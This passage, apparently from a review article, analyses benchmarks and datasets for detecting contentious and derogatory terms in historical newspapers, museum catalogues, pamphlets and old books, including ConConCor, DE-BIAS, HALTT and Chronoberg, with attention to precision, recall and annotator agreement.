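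| Detector | Contentious samples flagged | Other samples flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original instructions | 76% | 14% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, short question | 88% | 29% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, original instructions | 83% | 22% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, short question | 67% | 9% | 0.85 |
| Never flags anything | 0% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Each word's majority label | 69% | 5% | 0.89 |

The short question made GPT-4o flag more samples and Llama flag fewer, so a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. With the original instructions, GPT-4o's alpha with the human annotators was 0.53 and Llama's was 0.50. Zhao and colleagues point out that these values are close to the crowd workers' agreement with each other, 0.51 after filtering.

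The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the share of contentious samples that Zhao and colleagues report for each of their 88 words. A program that always gave the highlighted word's majority label, without reading the passage, would be right about 89% of the time, more often than either model. If it had to predict each sample from the other samples of the same word, it would still be right about 88% of the time.

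The comparison is unfair to the models, because the lookup program uses the annotators' labels and the models had seen none. The program would also be useless for a word that nobody had labelled. But it shows that a detector can get a high score on this corpus without understanding context. This is possible even though most of the words have both labels, because one of the labels is often very rare. For example, annotators found "Aziatisch" ("Asian") contentious in just 1 of 119 samples.

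A harder test would use only words that are often contentious and often not. For 22 of the words, including "slaaf" ("slave"), "ras" ("race") and "barbaren", annotators found between 21% and 64% of the samples contentious. On these words the lookup program would be right only 66% of the time, so a detector that did much better would have to be using the rest of the passage.

The models were most accurate on the 1,254 samples with a unanimous label, where GPT-4o scored 0.92 and Llama 0.88. These figures imply accuracies of about 0.72 and 0.65 on the rest. Filtering probably made some of the labels unanimous by removing annotators who disagreed. Zhao and colleagues also ran the same prompt several times to see whether a model's answers would vary as people's do. The models nearly always gave the same answer, so asking one model several times is not a substitute for asking several people.

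In some cases, the models clearly failed to use the passage. They often flagged "primitief" ("primitive") where it described the state of a plantation, and "koppensneller" ("headhunter") where it named a type of knife. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

Other apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. In some samples "marron" means "brown" and "homo" means "human". Annotators flagged these uses more often than the models did, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that some annotators may not have known the older meanings. A model that correctly read "marron" as a colour would then be marked wrong.

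### Present offence and past intent

The annotators used the standards of 2021 to judge words that journalists had written 80 to 131 years earlier. The corpus therefore measures whether a word may offend readers now, not whether the writer meant to insult anyone or how readers took the word at the time.

One sample is a list of donated objects, including a model of an "Eskimo" house, a metal statuette from Ceylon and a wooden idol. All seven experts labelled "Eskimo" as contentious. They were right under the instructions, since many of the people it refers to reject the name. But nothing in the list suggests contempt, and the writer was probably using the ordinary Dutch word of the time.

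An archive that wants to warn its readers or add an explanation to a catalogue is right to measure whether a term offends people today, but a historian tracing hostility towards a group needs a different measure. If the historian counted the words flagged by a detector trained on this corpus, they could mistake a neutral inventory for evidence of hostility and miss an article that attacked the same group in polite language.

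The choice of search words has a similar effect. The team took them from a guide that museum staff wrote in 2018, which covers words that still cause trouble in museums. The guide probably left out insults that were common in 1900 but later died out, so the team would not have searched for them.

A word can also appear in the corpus without the meaning that later made it sensitive. "Allochtoon" is one of the 11 words that annotators never found contentious. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues explain that it entered Dutch as a geological term and became a label for people of foreign origin only in the 1970s. The newspapers end in 1941, so the annotators can't have been judging that later use. A detector trained on these samples could wrongly treat the word as harmless in a modern museum text.

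The labels will also become outdated. Shortly before the guide appeared, the Dutch public broadcaster NOS announced that it would replace "blank", a traditional word for white people, with "wit", because critics objected to the positive associations of "blank". In the data Zhao and colleagues used, annotators found "blank" contentious in 4 of 19 samples. If usage keeps changing in this direction, a new panel might flag more of them, and a detector that matched the 2021 labels perfectly would be out of date.

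## The DE-BIAS benchmark: museum and archive records in five languages

ConConCor's annotators judged words in old newspapers. The DE-BIAS benchmark is for similar judgements about words in the catalogues of museums, archives and libraries, where a title or description may be a century old or quite recent. The EU-funded DE-BIAS project, which ran from January 2023 to December 2024, produced a vocabulary of contentious terms in five languages, software that searches catalogues for them, and a set of labelled texts for testing such software. The software now runs on Europeana, a website that brings together digitised collections from more than 3,200 European institutions.

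Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues (2025) describe all of this work in *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections*. They report the detector's precision but not its recall, mainly because they used the same vocabulary to find the test texts and to run the detector.

### The vocabulary

The vocabulary links 687 terms to 530 "contentious issues", which are short explanations of why a term may be a problem. Synonyms, spelling variants and gendered forms of a word can share an explanation. Each entry also includes advice for cataloguers on handling the term. For example, the entry for "Caucasian" traces the word to eighteenth-century race theory, advises caution when using it for people in general, and suggests "white" instead. It adds that the word is unproblematic for people from the Caucasus.

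DE-BIAS took this structure from *A Knowledge Graph of Contentious Terminology for Inclusive Representation of Cultural Heritage*, in which Nesterov, Hollink and colleagues turned the museum guide *Words Matter* into a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores information as links between items, so software can go from a term to its explanation and then to a suggested replacement. Their graph covers 75 English and 83 Dutch terms. They warn that it presents the European viewpoint of a single organisation and that new discussions have emerged since the guide was written. The DE-BIAS team added three languages, categories of bias, and a mark for terms that need checking in context.

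The team consulted more than 170 glossaries, dictionaries and research publications. It also held 12 sessions with affected communities and their allies, in which more than 60 people took part. Participants searched Europeana and other databases for contentious terms, debated what they found, and reviewed draft explanations. Each session focused on one theme in one language.

| Language | Terms | Theme of the community sessions |
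|---|---|---|
| English | 220 | Gender and sexual identity |
| German | 163 | Ethnic and religious identity, with Jewish communities |
| Dutch | 161 | Migration and colonial history |
| French | 75 | Migration and colonial history |
| Italian | 68 | Gender and sexual identity |

Jewish participants reviewed the German terms about Jewish people, but the German terms about sexuality had no equivalent review. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues say they lacked the time and money to cover every theme in every language.

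The five lists are not translations of each other. "Queer" is on the English list because it was an insult before LGBTQ+ people reclaimed it. Italian speakers borrowed the word more recently, with only a positive meaning, so the Italian list leaves it out. These differences make each list more accurate, but they also make the benchmark five different tests. A higher score in Italian than in Dutch therefore doesn't show that a detector works better in Italian.

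About a quarter of the terms are ambiguous. "Ape", for example, is an ordinary name for some primates, but racists have also used it to demean people of African and Asian descent.

### About five texts for each term

Contentious terms are rare in catalogues, so a random sample would have contained few of them. Instead, the team used the matching part of its own software to search 5 million Europeana records for listed terms, then selected texts from the matches.

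In an earlier run on 6.7 million records, the software found only about two-thirds of the 607 terms then in the vocabulary, as Taes, Truyen and colleagues (2024) report in *D5.2 Recommendations to represent diversity in metadata*. For terms missing from Europeana, the team took texts from Wikipedia, online dictionaries and other heritage websites. In a few cases, it had ChatGPT write extra examples, which experts then reviewed.

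The finished test set has about 3,700 texts, an average of about five per term. The team kept the number of texts per term fairly even so that common terms would not dominate. Five texts per term are enough for an overall score but too few for a reliable score on any one term, since changing a single label could move that term's score by 20 percentage points. The borrowed and generated texts may also be easier than real records, because a dictionary example usually shows a word in a typical use, while a catalogue entry may consist of two words and a date.

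The team recruited 145 people, including subject experts, heritage professionals and members of affected communities, to check the software's detections. They saw each detected term in its text and voted for or against the detection. They cast more than 10,000 votes on more than 3,000 detections, a little over three votes per detection.

If the votes for and against differed by less than two, the organisers reviewed the case, taking the voters' comments into account. The average detection had only about three votes, so one dissenting voter was often enough to send it to the organisers. The paper doesn't say how many cases they decided, and it gives no alpha or kappa, so readers can't tell how much the voters disagreed. They can with IYKYK and ConConCor. Because voters were shown each detection and asked whether it was right, they may also have accepted some that they wouldn't have marked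 themselves in an unmarked text.

### From a catalogue entry to a flag

Suppose a Dutch museum has a record entitled "Model van een slavenschip" ("Model of a slave ship") and the vocabulary lists "slaaf" ("slave"). A simple search for "slaaf" would miss it. The detector processes the title in several steps:

1. It splits compound words, which are common in Dutch and German. "Slavenschip" becomes "slaven" and "schip".
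2. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "slaven" becomes "slaaf". This is called lemmatisation. The team wrote 162 extra rules for terms that the standard software got wrong, since many of them are old or rare.
3. It compares the result with the vocabulary and accepts only exact matches. Otherwise "race" would match "trace" and "ape" would match "aperture".
4. It discards matches that are part of a name. "Mohr", for example, is an offensive German word for a Black person but also a surname.
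5. If the vocabulary marks the term as ambiguous, a language model receives the text and the vocabulary's explanation, and answers yes or no to whether the use is contentious.

According to *D3.2 Report on the functionality of the DE-BIAS tool* (Menis and Liartis, 2024), the language model receives only the field that contains the term, such as the title, and not the rest of the record or a picture of the object. This makes a subject heading of one or two words hard to judge. If the model gives an unclear answer, the software drops the match. Both the limited context and the dropped matches affect what the detector misses.

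The name filter in that version also dropped matches inside the names of organisations, historical events, laws and works of art. This prevented many false alarms, but it could also drop an old derogatory term in a painting's title. The English vocabulary used only American spelling at the time, so the detector could miss some British variants.

### What the filters add

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested the detector with and without its two filters, using Mixtral-8x7B as the language model. The last column of the table shows the estimated time to process the 690 million characters of text in the 5 million records, based on the speeds they measured.

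| Version | Precision | Characters per second | Time for 5 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 0.70 | 15,112 | 13 hours |
| With name filter | 0.71 | 15,092 | 13 hours |
| With language model | 0.86 | 787 | 10 days |
| With both | 0.87 | 813 | 10 days |

Matching alone flags nearly every text in the test set, as a word list does on Slur-Corpus, so a useful detector has to score above 0.70. Adding both filters reduces wrong flags from 30 to 13 per 100. Almost all of the improvement comes from the language model, which also makes the detector about 19 times slower. The name filter would probably help more on a real catalogue, where fields such as "creator" contain mostly names.

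The team then compared seven language models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

| Language | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| German | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Italian | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| All five | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the number of ambiguous terms in each list. The French and Italian lists contain few, so the language model rarely has to resolve an ambiguity, and even the weakest model reaches at least 0.95 in those languages. The Dutch list contains many, including the everyday words for "white", "black" and "brown". The researchers also suspect that the models were trained on relatively little Dutch text.

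The Dutch and English parts of the benchmark are the most useful for comparing language models, while the French and Italian parts mostly test whether the vocabulary and the matching are sound. Newer models would probably do better on the ambiguous terms, since all seven models tested date from early 2025 or before. The team asked the models for only a yes or no because letting them reason first made the detector too slow for millions of records.

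### Precision without recall

The DE-BIAS test set can't be used to measure a detector's recall across a whole catalogue because its makers, like those of Slur-Corpus, found the texts by searching for terms they already knew. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues acknowledge this and report only precision.

Precision alone can mislead because a detector can raise it by flagging fewer terms. Suppose the matching step finds 1,000 terms, of which 700 are contentious. The table compares two hypothetical filters.

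| | Contentious, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision | Contentious, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful filter | 700 | 105 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Overcautious filter | 350 | 52 | 0.87 | 350 |

The two filters have the same precision, but the overcautious one loses half of the terms it should have kept. The real detector is probably closer to the careful one, since its language model checks only the ambiguous terms and most matches never reach it. But the detector drops every match for which the model gives an unclear answer, which favours precision over recall.

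Researchers could use the existing labels for a partial check by calculating the share of confirmed detections that remain after both filters. In the table, this share would be 100% for the careful filter and 50% for the overcautious one. The paper doesn't report this figure. Anyone who uses the benchmark to compare detectors should publish it alongside precision.

Even that check would not cover terms that are missing from the vocabulary or that the matching step fails to recognise. Some gaps in the vocabulary are deliberate. Taes and colleagues mention a glossary that lists "control", "conspiracy" and "diseases" as words with antisemitic uses. The project left them out because they would have caused too many false alarms, and it detected few antisemitic terms overall. Leaving them out protects precision, but antisemitic descriptions that rely on such words will go unflagged.

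Voters could point out terms the software had missed. Their comments helped improve the vocabulary, but they can't replace a count of misses, because nobody searched a representative set of records in full. A proper estimate of recall would need random sampling, which *HateDay* uses for tweets.

Putting precision first is reasonable on a public website. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that too many wrong flags would make visitors distrust the system and could trivialise the terms that deserve attention. The argument is weaker for a museum that wants to review its own catalogue. A cataloguer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but has no reason to open a record that the software didn't flag.

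### 77,000 flags on Europeana

The team ran the detector on more than 7.9 million Europeana records, and it produced over 77,000 flags, or about one for every 100 records. Visitors to the website can see the flagged term highlighted on the page with an explanation from the vocabulary. The software doesn't change the museum's wording.

It is tempting to estimate the number of wrong flags from the precision of 0.87:

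77,000 × (1 − 0.87) = about 10,000

But this would be correct only if the test set had the same mix of terms as Europeana, and the team deliberately gave it a different one. The test set includes about as many texts for a rare word as for a common one, whereas on Europeana a few common words can produce a large share of the flags.

For example, imagine a test set with ten terms and the same number of flags for each. The detector is right 95% of the time for nine terms and 15% of the time for the tenth, an ordinary colour word. Its precision is 0.87:

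(9 × 0.95 + 0.15) / 10 = 0.87

If the colour word accounts for half of the flags in a real catalogue, precision falls to 0.55 and about 35,000 of 77,000 flags would be wrong. If it accounts for 1%, precision rises to 0.94 and about 4,500 would be wrong.

After the run on 6.7 million records, Taes and colleagues removed 11 common terms from their charts because the vast majority of the detections were false. Eight were colour words, such as the Italian for "yellow" and the Dutch for "black". The other three were "exchange", "costume" and the German for "dwarf". They kept "Oriental" in English (1,825 detections) and "lokaal" ("local") in Dutch (1,037), two terms with high counts that still needed checking.

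That run came before the final version of the detector, so some of its errors may no longer be among the 77,000 flags. Having people judge a random sample of the flags would test this directly. A sample of 400 would give the precision on Europeana to within about three percentage points. It would not measure how many terms the detector missed, but it would take little work compared with the original labelling.

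### A much longer list from Wiktionary

Some of the same researchers later built a word list with far less human work. For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) collected words that Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, marks with labels such as "derogatory" or "offensive". For English and French, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 removed terms that were not inherently derogatory towards a group, sorted the rest by the kind of group they target, and wrote a description of each term. People did the filtering and sorting for Greek.

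| Language | Terms collected | Terms kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11,310 | 3,904 |
| French | 3,749 | 1,644 |
| Greek | 965 | 288 |

Two legal professionals reviewed the whole Greek list and 10% of the English and French entries. They found more than 90% of the results satisfactory, and most of the others needed only small corrections. It isn't clear whether their English sample included any of the 7,406 terms that the model had discarded. If it didn't, they would not have caught derogatory terms that the model discarded by mistake.

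The English list is almost 18 times as long as the DE-BIAS one, but it covers words that are insulting in themselves. It would be a poor guide to a term like "Third World", a DE-BIAS entry that many people have used without meaning to insult anyone. The DE-BIAS vocabulary concentrates on terms that the team had found or expected to find in catalogues, so it probably omits many recent internet slurs.

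Liartis and colleagues also measured recall. They selected 1,600 tweets from existing datasets, aiming for a rough balance of hateful and harmless ones. The tweets did not have to contain a listed term. Three people labelled each tweet. The table shows the English results with Claude as the language model.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, with a language-model check | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
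| Language model without the list | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Flag if either one flags | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The word-list detector works much like the DE-BIAS one. It has excellent precision but a recall of only 0.29, missing about seven in ten hateful tweets, mostly because they contain no listed term. The DE-BIAS detector's recall could be much higher, since its task is to find contentious terms rather than hateful messages in general.

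Adding the list still raised recall from 0.76 to 0.89 with almost no loss of precision, so the model caught many tweets it had missed on its own. With a smaller Llama-based model, the list left F1 unchanged in English but raised it from 0.67 to 0.81 in French. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is from early 2025, and a newer model that knows more slurs might gain less from a list.

### Terms that catalogues inherit

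Contentious terms may also enter a museum's records from a shared vocabulary. In the run reported by Taes and colleagues, 18% of detections were in the subject field, where cataloguers often choose headings from such a vocabulary. If the vocabulary's preferred name for a group is offensive, that name can spread to every catalogue that uses the vocabulary.

Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023), in *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, took the terms in the earlier knowledge graph and searched for them in four structured datasets that other websites and programs can reuse: Wikidata, which volunteers edit; the Getty Art & Architecture Thesaurus, which many museums use; and two lexical databases, one English and one Dutch. They found more than 203,000 matches in English and 47,000 in Dutch.

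Many of the matches were irrelevant, such as "primitive" in "primitive data type". To find the relevant ones, the researchers compared the text around each match with text that used the term in its contentious sense. They kept up to ten of the closest entries for each term in each resource, 2,307 in total. Two annotators checked a sample of 240 and judged 72% relevant, with an inter-annotator agreement of 0.80 (Krippendorff's alpha).

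That suggests that more than 1,600 of the selected entries use a term in its contentious sense. The total in the four resources is probably higher, because the researchers kept so few entries for each common term. Like the DE-BIAS score, the 72% measures precision, so the number of missed entries is unknown.

Few entries had any sign that a contentious term was outdated or offensive. Among the selected entries with such a term as their main name, 21 of 657 in Wikidata and 14 of 91 in the Getty thesaurus had one. These warnings could also be inconsistent across languages. The Getty entry for "Pygmy" has an English note that using the word for a culture is considered pejorative, but its Dutch name has no such mark.

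Automatically replacing the terms would make some records wrong and harder to find. More than 8,500 of the English matches for "colored" are in the titles of records about American Civil War soldiers, including those of the "1st US Colored Infantry", which was the regiment's official name. Explaining the term would be more useful, although a detector that ignores the names of organisations might never flag it.

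Editors also disagree about the right wording. After the researchers collected their data, someone changed the main name of the Wikidata entry "enslaved person" to "slave", which *Words Matter* advises against. In another entry, an editor replaced "Berbers" with "Amazigh", the name the guide prefers.

### Objections from heritage professionals

In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025) discussed this kind of software with ten heritage professionals at the University of Edinburgh. The participants reviewed classifiers designed to detect gender bias in the university's archive catalogue rather than DE-BIAS, but most of their concerns apply to both.

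Participants worried first about losing information. Old records often identify a woman only as "Mrs" and a surname, and one participant had used such a title to work out who a woman in a painting was. If a cataloguer removed the title, that clue would be lost. Havens and colleagues replied that their labels draw attention to language and are not instructions to delete it.

People raised the same concern about DE-BIAS, fearing that it would "sanitize" catalogues. The project responds by leaving the original wording in place and explaining it, which most of its community participants also wanted. DE-BIAS's *Bias types and patterns* (2024) recommends the same. The team considered adding the suggested alternatives to records as extra search terms, so that someone searching for a modern word could find an old description, but decided against it because the right alternative depends on the context.

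The Edinburgh participants also wanted to know whether a description was written by the original collector or by a colleague last year, since only the recent one reflects current practice. DE-BIAS can't make this distinction. The date of a description is often unknown, so the team designed the vocabulary to flag a term the same way however old the description is.

A harder problem arises when people with a legitimate interest in a record disagree. One participant described a historical person who had called themselves a "Highland traveler". A present-day member of the same community asked the archive to use "Gypsy Roma Traveler" instead. A yes/no label on the older term doesn't help the archive choose between the person's own words and the community's current preference. The participants thought it best to include both with an explanation, although they disliked how clumsy the descriptions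 would become.

The participants were still interested in using such software to choose which records to review, provided that a cataloguer made the final decision. They asked no questions about the charts of the classifiers' correct and incorrect results. They were more interested in what kinds of language the classifiers picked out, and some wanted to try the classifiers on collections they already knew well.

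### Bias by omission

A record can be biased without containing any contentious terms. Participants in the DE-BIAS sessions said that some descriptions left out a person's same-sex relationship, and that others described a community's culture from an uninformed outside view. The detector found few terms related to sexuality on Europeana. Taes and colleagues attribute this to the "persistent invisibility" of LGBTQ+ stories in museum collections, so the low count doesn't show that the records are fair. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues accept that term-detection software can't fully address the problem.

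Havens and colleagues tried to detect omissions directly. Their training data comes from 11,888 catalogue descriptions, and one of the labels is "Omission", for text that leaves out a person's identity or contribution. For example, a description of a group portrait names Marie Laurencin, Guillaume Apollinaire and Pablo Picasso, but refers to a fourth person only as "his mistress".

The annotators found this label difficult, and the average F1 between their labels was only 0.43. The classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.68 against the annotators' combined labels. However, they had also been trained on these annotators' combined labels, including any habits and mistakes in them, so the higher scores don't mean that the classifiers recognise omissions better than people do.

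Also, the classifiers can detect only the omissions that the wording reveals. "His mistress" shows that the cataloguer left a woman unnamed. If the description had not mentioned her, a classifier would have had nothing to flag.

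## HALTT, Chronoberg and property deeds: English text across two centuries

The DE-BIAS software ignores a text's age, but a historian needs to know what a word meant at the time. For English, researchers have built a lexicon of words that became insults, a labelled set of sixteenth-century pamphlets and a collection of dated books. None of these is yet a full benchmark for derogatory terms in old text. The best results on historical documents come from a much narrower task, finding racist clauses in property deeds.

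### How "snowflake" became an insult

"Snowflake" has meant a flake of snow since at least the early eighteenth century. Merriam-Webster's *No, 'Snowflake' as a Slang Term Did Not Begin with 'Fight Club'* traces the other meanings it has had since then.

| Period | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Early 1860s, in Missouri | Someone who opposed the abolition of slavery |
| 1970s | A disparaging word for a white man, or for a Black man seen as acting white |
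| Since about 2000 | Someone who thinks they are special, and later someone who takes offence too easily |

The current insult "snowflake" probably comes from *Fight Club*, a 1996 novel in which one character tells the others they are not a "beautiful and unique snowflake". Self-help books and posters had already used the comparison as a compliment. After the novel, people began using the word for young adults who supposedly thought themselves too special for ordinary difficulties. By the 2016 US election, people on the political right commonly used it to insult people on the left.

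The old sense survived alongside the new one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) call this polysemy retention (polysemy means that a word has several senses). It makes detection harder because a sentence like "the snowflakes are melting" could be about the weather or a group of protesters.

HALTT ("A HAte Lexicon Through Time") lists 19 English words that have both derogatory and non-derogatory senses. Some were names for plants, animals or objects, such as "pansy", "swine" and "ratchet". Others were personal names or words for a social role, such as "karen" and "wench", or began as technical or descriptive terms, such as "inbred".

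### From 21,263 candidates to 19 words

The team merged nine existing lexicons, including Hatebase and Wiktionary's lists of derogatory terms, and then removed words in stages.

| What the team kept | Words left |
|---|---|
| Every entry in the nine lexicons | 21,263 |
| Singular words of at least four letters with a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Words with a derogatory and a neutral sense, no more than 30 definitions, and enough uses in old and modern text | 2,503 |
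| Words that passed a test based only on their definitions | 522 |
| Words that two language models judged hateful in one era but not the other | 23 |
| Words that passed a manual review | 19 |

The four-letter minimum applied at the start has the side effect of removing "gay", one of the best-known English words to have changed meaning.

"Enough uses" means at least four in each of two collections and no more than 100,000 in total. The older collection has about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964. The newer one has more than 52 million posts from 2001 to 2024, nearly all from extremist forums. Neither covers 1965 to 2000, when "snowflake" became a racial insult and *Fight Club* appeared.

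The team found "snowflake" 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern posts. The counts don't separate the word's senses, so some of the newspaper uses may refer to Missouri's opponents of abolition. They also don't separate words from names. "Nutter" appears 5,734 times in the newspapers, and many of those are probably the surname rather than the word for someone who gathers nuts.

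The published table has other oddities. It has no row for "ratchet", and it gives a count for "knocker" where the lexicon has "knacker". It also shows only 186 uses of a common homophobic slur in the modern posts, which is surprisingly few for extremist forums. The team may have searched only part of the collection.

The finished lexicon has 117 senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. "Snowflake" has six neutral senses, including one for a European plant, and three derogatory ones. Some of the senses overlap because the team took them from Wiktionary, where volunteers often write several similar definitions.

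### The hidden-word test

Language models learn mostly from recent text, so they may classify a word by how people regard it today. To reduce this bias, the team gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the word's definitions without the word itself and asked whether at least one meaning was offensive and at least one was not.

For "snowflake", the model would have received definitions describing "a crystal of snow" and a person who is hypersensitive to insult. The correct answer is "True". Hiding the word gives only partial protection, since the first definition makes the word easy to guess.

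A bigger problem with the test is that, if Wiktionary's tags are right, the correct answer was "True" for all 2,503 words. In the previous stage, the team had kept only words with both a derogatory and a neutral sense in Wiktionary.

One version of the prompt, which included two worked examples and some quotations, came close to that and kept 2,427 of them. The team considered this too weak a filter and chose a version without examples or quotations, which kept 522 and discarded 1,981. They checked a sample by hand but published no error rate, so the number of suitable words lost at this stage is unknown.

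### Two prompts, one historical and one modern

Next, the team gave the 522 words to two of Google's language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They used one prompt to have the model answer as a linguist from the early twentieth century, and another to have it answer as a modern computational linguist. In both, they asked which words were hateful in that linguist's era. If a word appeared in only one of the two answers, they treated it as a word whose meaning may have changed.

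The historical prompt includes some of the answers, since it states that words like "retarded" and "snowflake" are not offensive. Both words are in the final lexicon, so their presence there is poor evidence that the method works.

The same prompt includes the statement that "eskimo" is offensive, yet a Dutch newspaper of roughly that period used the word in a plain list of donated objects. If a model labels "eskimo" offensive in both eras because of the prompt, the method can't detect any change in how offensive the word was.

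The two prompts also define the target differently. The historical prompt covers words that attack people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, while the modern one also includes words that demean people in other "social categories". "Scab", meaning a strikebreaker, could therefore count as derogatory only under the modern definition, even though its meaning hasn't changed. American trade unionists were already calling strikebreakers "scabs" in the nineteenth century, and "swine" was an insult long before that. A cleaner experiment would use the same definition in both prompts and change only the date.

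### Low agreement between runs

The models' answers varied a great deal. When the team ran the same model ten times, any two of its lists of changed words overlapped by about 20% on average. Lists from different models overlapped by about 5%. If overlap means shared words as a share of all the words on either list, two lists of 12 words with four in common would overlap by 20%:

4 / (12 + 12 − 4) = 0.20

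The team dealt with this by combining each model's ten lists. Gemini 3 Pro had named 48 words in total and Gemini 3 Flash 36, with 23 on both combined lists. Two random selections of those sizes from 522 words would share only about three:

48 × 36 / 522 = 3.3

So the models' choices were far from random. But a word needed to appear only once in ten runs of each model to qualify. With more runs, the combined lists could have grown but not shrunk, so the number 23 depends partly on how many runs the team did.

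People then read the definitions of the 23 words and up to ten uses of each word per collection. They removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan".

Five of the remaining 19 words were controls that the team had chosen in advance as clear examples: "karen", "snowflake", "ratchet", "shill" and "thuggish". All five passed every stage, which shows that the process keeps these obvious cases but not how many less obvious ones it lost. Measuring that would require a separate list of words known to have changed, chosen by people who had no part in designing the filters.

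### Why every word became more offensive

All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to comparing newspapers, which rarely printed insults, with forums full of them. An insult common in speech in 1900 would be hard to find in the newspapers, so if people still used it in 2020, it would appear to be new.

The one-way result is therefore not evidence that English has become more hostile. The team points out that slurs can also fall out of use or lose their force when the people they target reclaim them.

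Nobody has published a detector's score on HALTT. The lexicon contains senses and word counts but no labelled passages, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from it alone. Franzese and colleagues suggest using it to check whether moderation systems flag harmless uses, such as "curry" for food. To do that, someone would first have to collect passages containing each word and label the sense the writer intended.

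### Catholics as "foxes"

Words can also lose a derogatory sense. In 1592 the Protestant writer Andrew Willet wrote of his religious opponents, "They are the foxes that destroy the lords vineyard". English Protestants often used "foxes" in this way, but few readers today would recognise it as a term of abuse for Catholics.

The example comes from *Towards Detecting Lexical Change of Hate Speech in Historical Data* (Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues, 2023), which compared English religious pamphlets from 1530–1552 and 1580–1603. The researchers chose 100 plural nouns and drew ten pairs of sentences for each, some from a single period and some from both. For each pair, a historian rated how closely the word's two meanings were related and how hateful each use was. A second historian rated the pairs for half of the words.

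The two historians often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.25 for meaning and 0.32 for hatefulness. Of the 50 words both rated, 7 counted as hateful under the first historian's ratings and 35 under the second's. The scoring rule exaggerates this gap, because a single "weakly hateful" use made a word count as hateful.

The team used these ratings to test two automatic measures based on MacBERTh, a BERT-type model trained on English texts from 1450 to 1950. To measure change, they hid the word in up to 100 passages from each period and compared the words the model predicted in its place. To measure hatefulness, they started with ten pairs of words for the same people, one insulting and one not, such as "papists" and "catholikes". They averaged the differences between the model's numerical representations of the paired words and used the result as a scale for placing other words.

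The second measure missed "foxes", probably because the insult is a metaphor. It also wrongly rated the personal name "anselmus", which often appears in hostile passages, as hateful.

The team combined the two measures to find words that were both hateful and changed in meaning, with a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.53. By the historians' average ratings, 19 of the 50 words belonged in this category. Putting all 50 words in the category would give a precision of 0.38, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.55, slightly higher than the team's method achieved.

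The "hateful and changed" category is also too broad, because it could include a word that was equally hateful in both periods but gained an unrelated harmless sense. The study remains valuable for its labels, because Hoeken and colleagues asked people who knew the period to judge what the words conveyed at the time.

### Modern detectors on old books

*Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested modern hate speech detectors on a far larger collection of 25,061 English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The books were published between 1750 and 2000 and contain about 91 million sentences.

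The library often lists the date when volunteers digitised a book rather than when it was first published, so the team took publication dates from Open Library, an online catalogue. In a check of 100 books, these dates were off by about three years on average, which matters little when the periods are 50 years long. A more serious weakness is that copyright leaves few books from after the 1920s. Almost a quarter of the books are classed as fiction, so a hateful sentence may belong to a character the author meant readers to dislike.

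The team first compared nine detectors on *HateCheck*. A RoBERTa model from Facebook did best, with an accuracy of 0.96. Perspective API had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.39.

RoBERTa flagged 3.3 million sentences in the books, nearly 4% of the total, but Perspective gave 72% of those a score below 0.1 out of 1. Given this disagreement, Hegde and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had a high rate of false alarms. Its excellent result on short modern test sentences did not carry over to old books.

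They then checked by hand a sample of the sentences that both detectors rated as likely to be hateful.

| Perspective score | Sentences flagged by RoBERTa | Sentences checked | Judged hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 68,540 | 100 | 84% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 22,213 | 100 | 95% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 5,116 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 470 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 11 | 11 | 100% |

Together, these groups contain 96,350 sentences (the published total, 127,366, doesn't match the rows), with an estimated precision of 87%. That precision is higher than one might expect from modern detectors on old text, but the sample covers only sentences on which the two detectors largely agreed. The team didn't check the other 3.2 million sentences that RoBERTa flagged, or look for hateful sentences that it missed, so recall is unknown. They also combined all the periods, so readers can't tell from the table whether the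 detectors did worse on older books.

To compare periods, the team measured sentiment automatically instead of using human labels. They scored how positive or negative each word was in each 50-year period, from −1 to 1, by averaging modern human ratings of the 20 rated words used most similarly at the time. "Homeless", for example, fell from 0.11 in the late eighteenth century to −0.62 in the early nineteenth. They then averaged the scores of the adjectives, verbs and adverbs in each clause, and used the lowest clause average as the sentence's score.

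Hegde and colleagues reasoned that a hateful sentence can't have positive sentiment. By this test, the sentiment scores contradicted 59% of RoBERTa's hate flags in the earliest periods and 50% in the latest. They take this as a sign that the detectors struggle more with older language.

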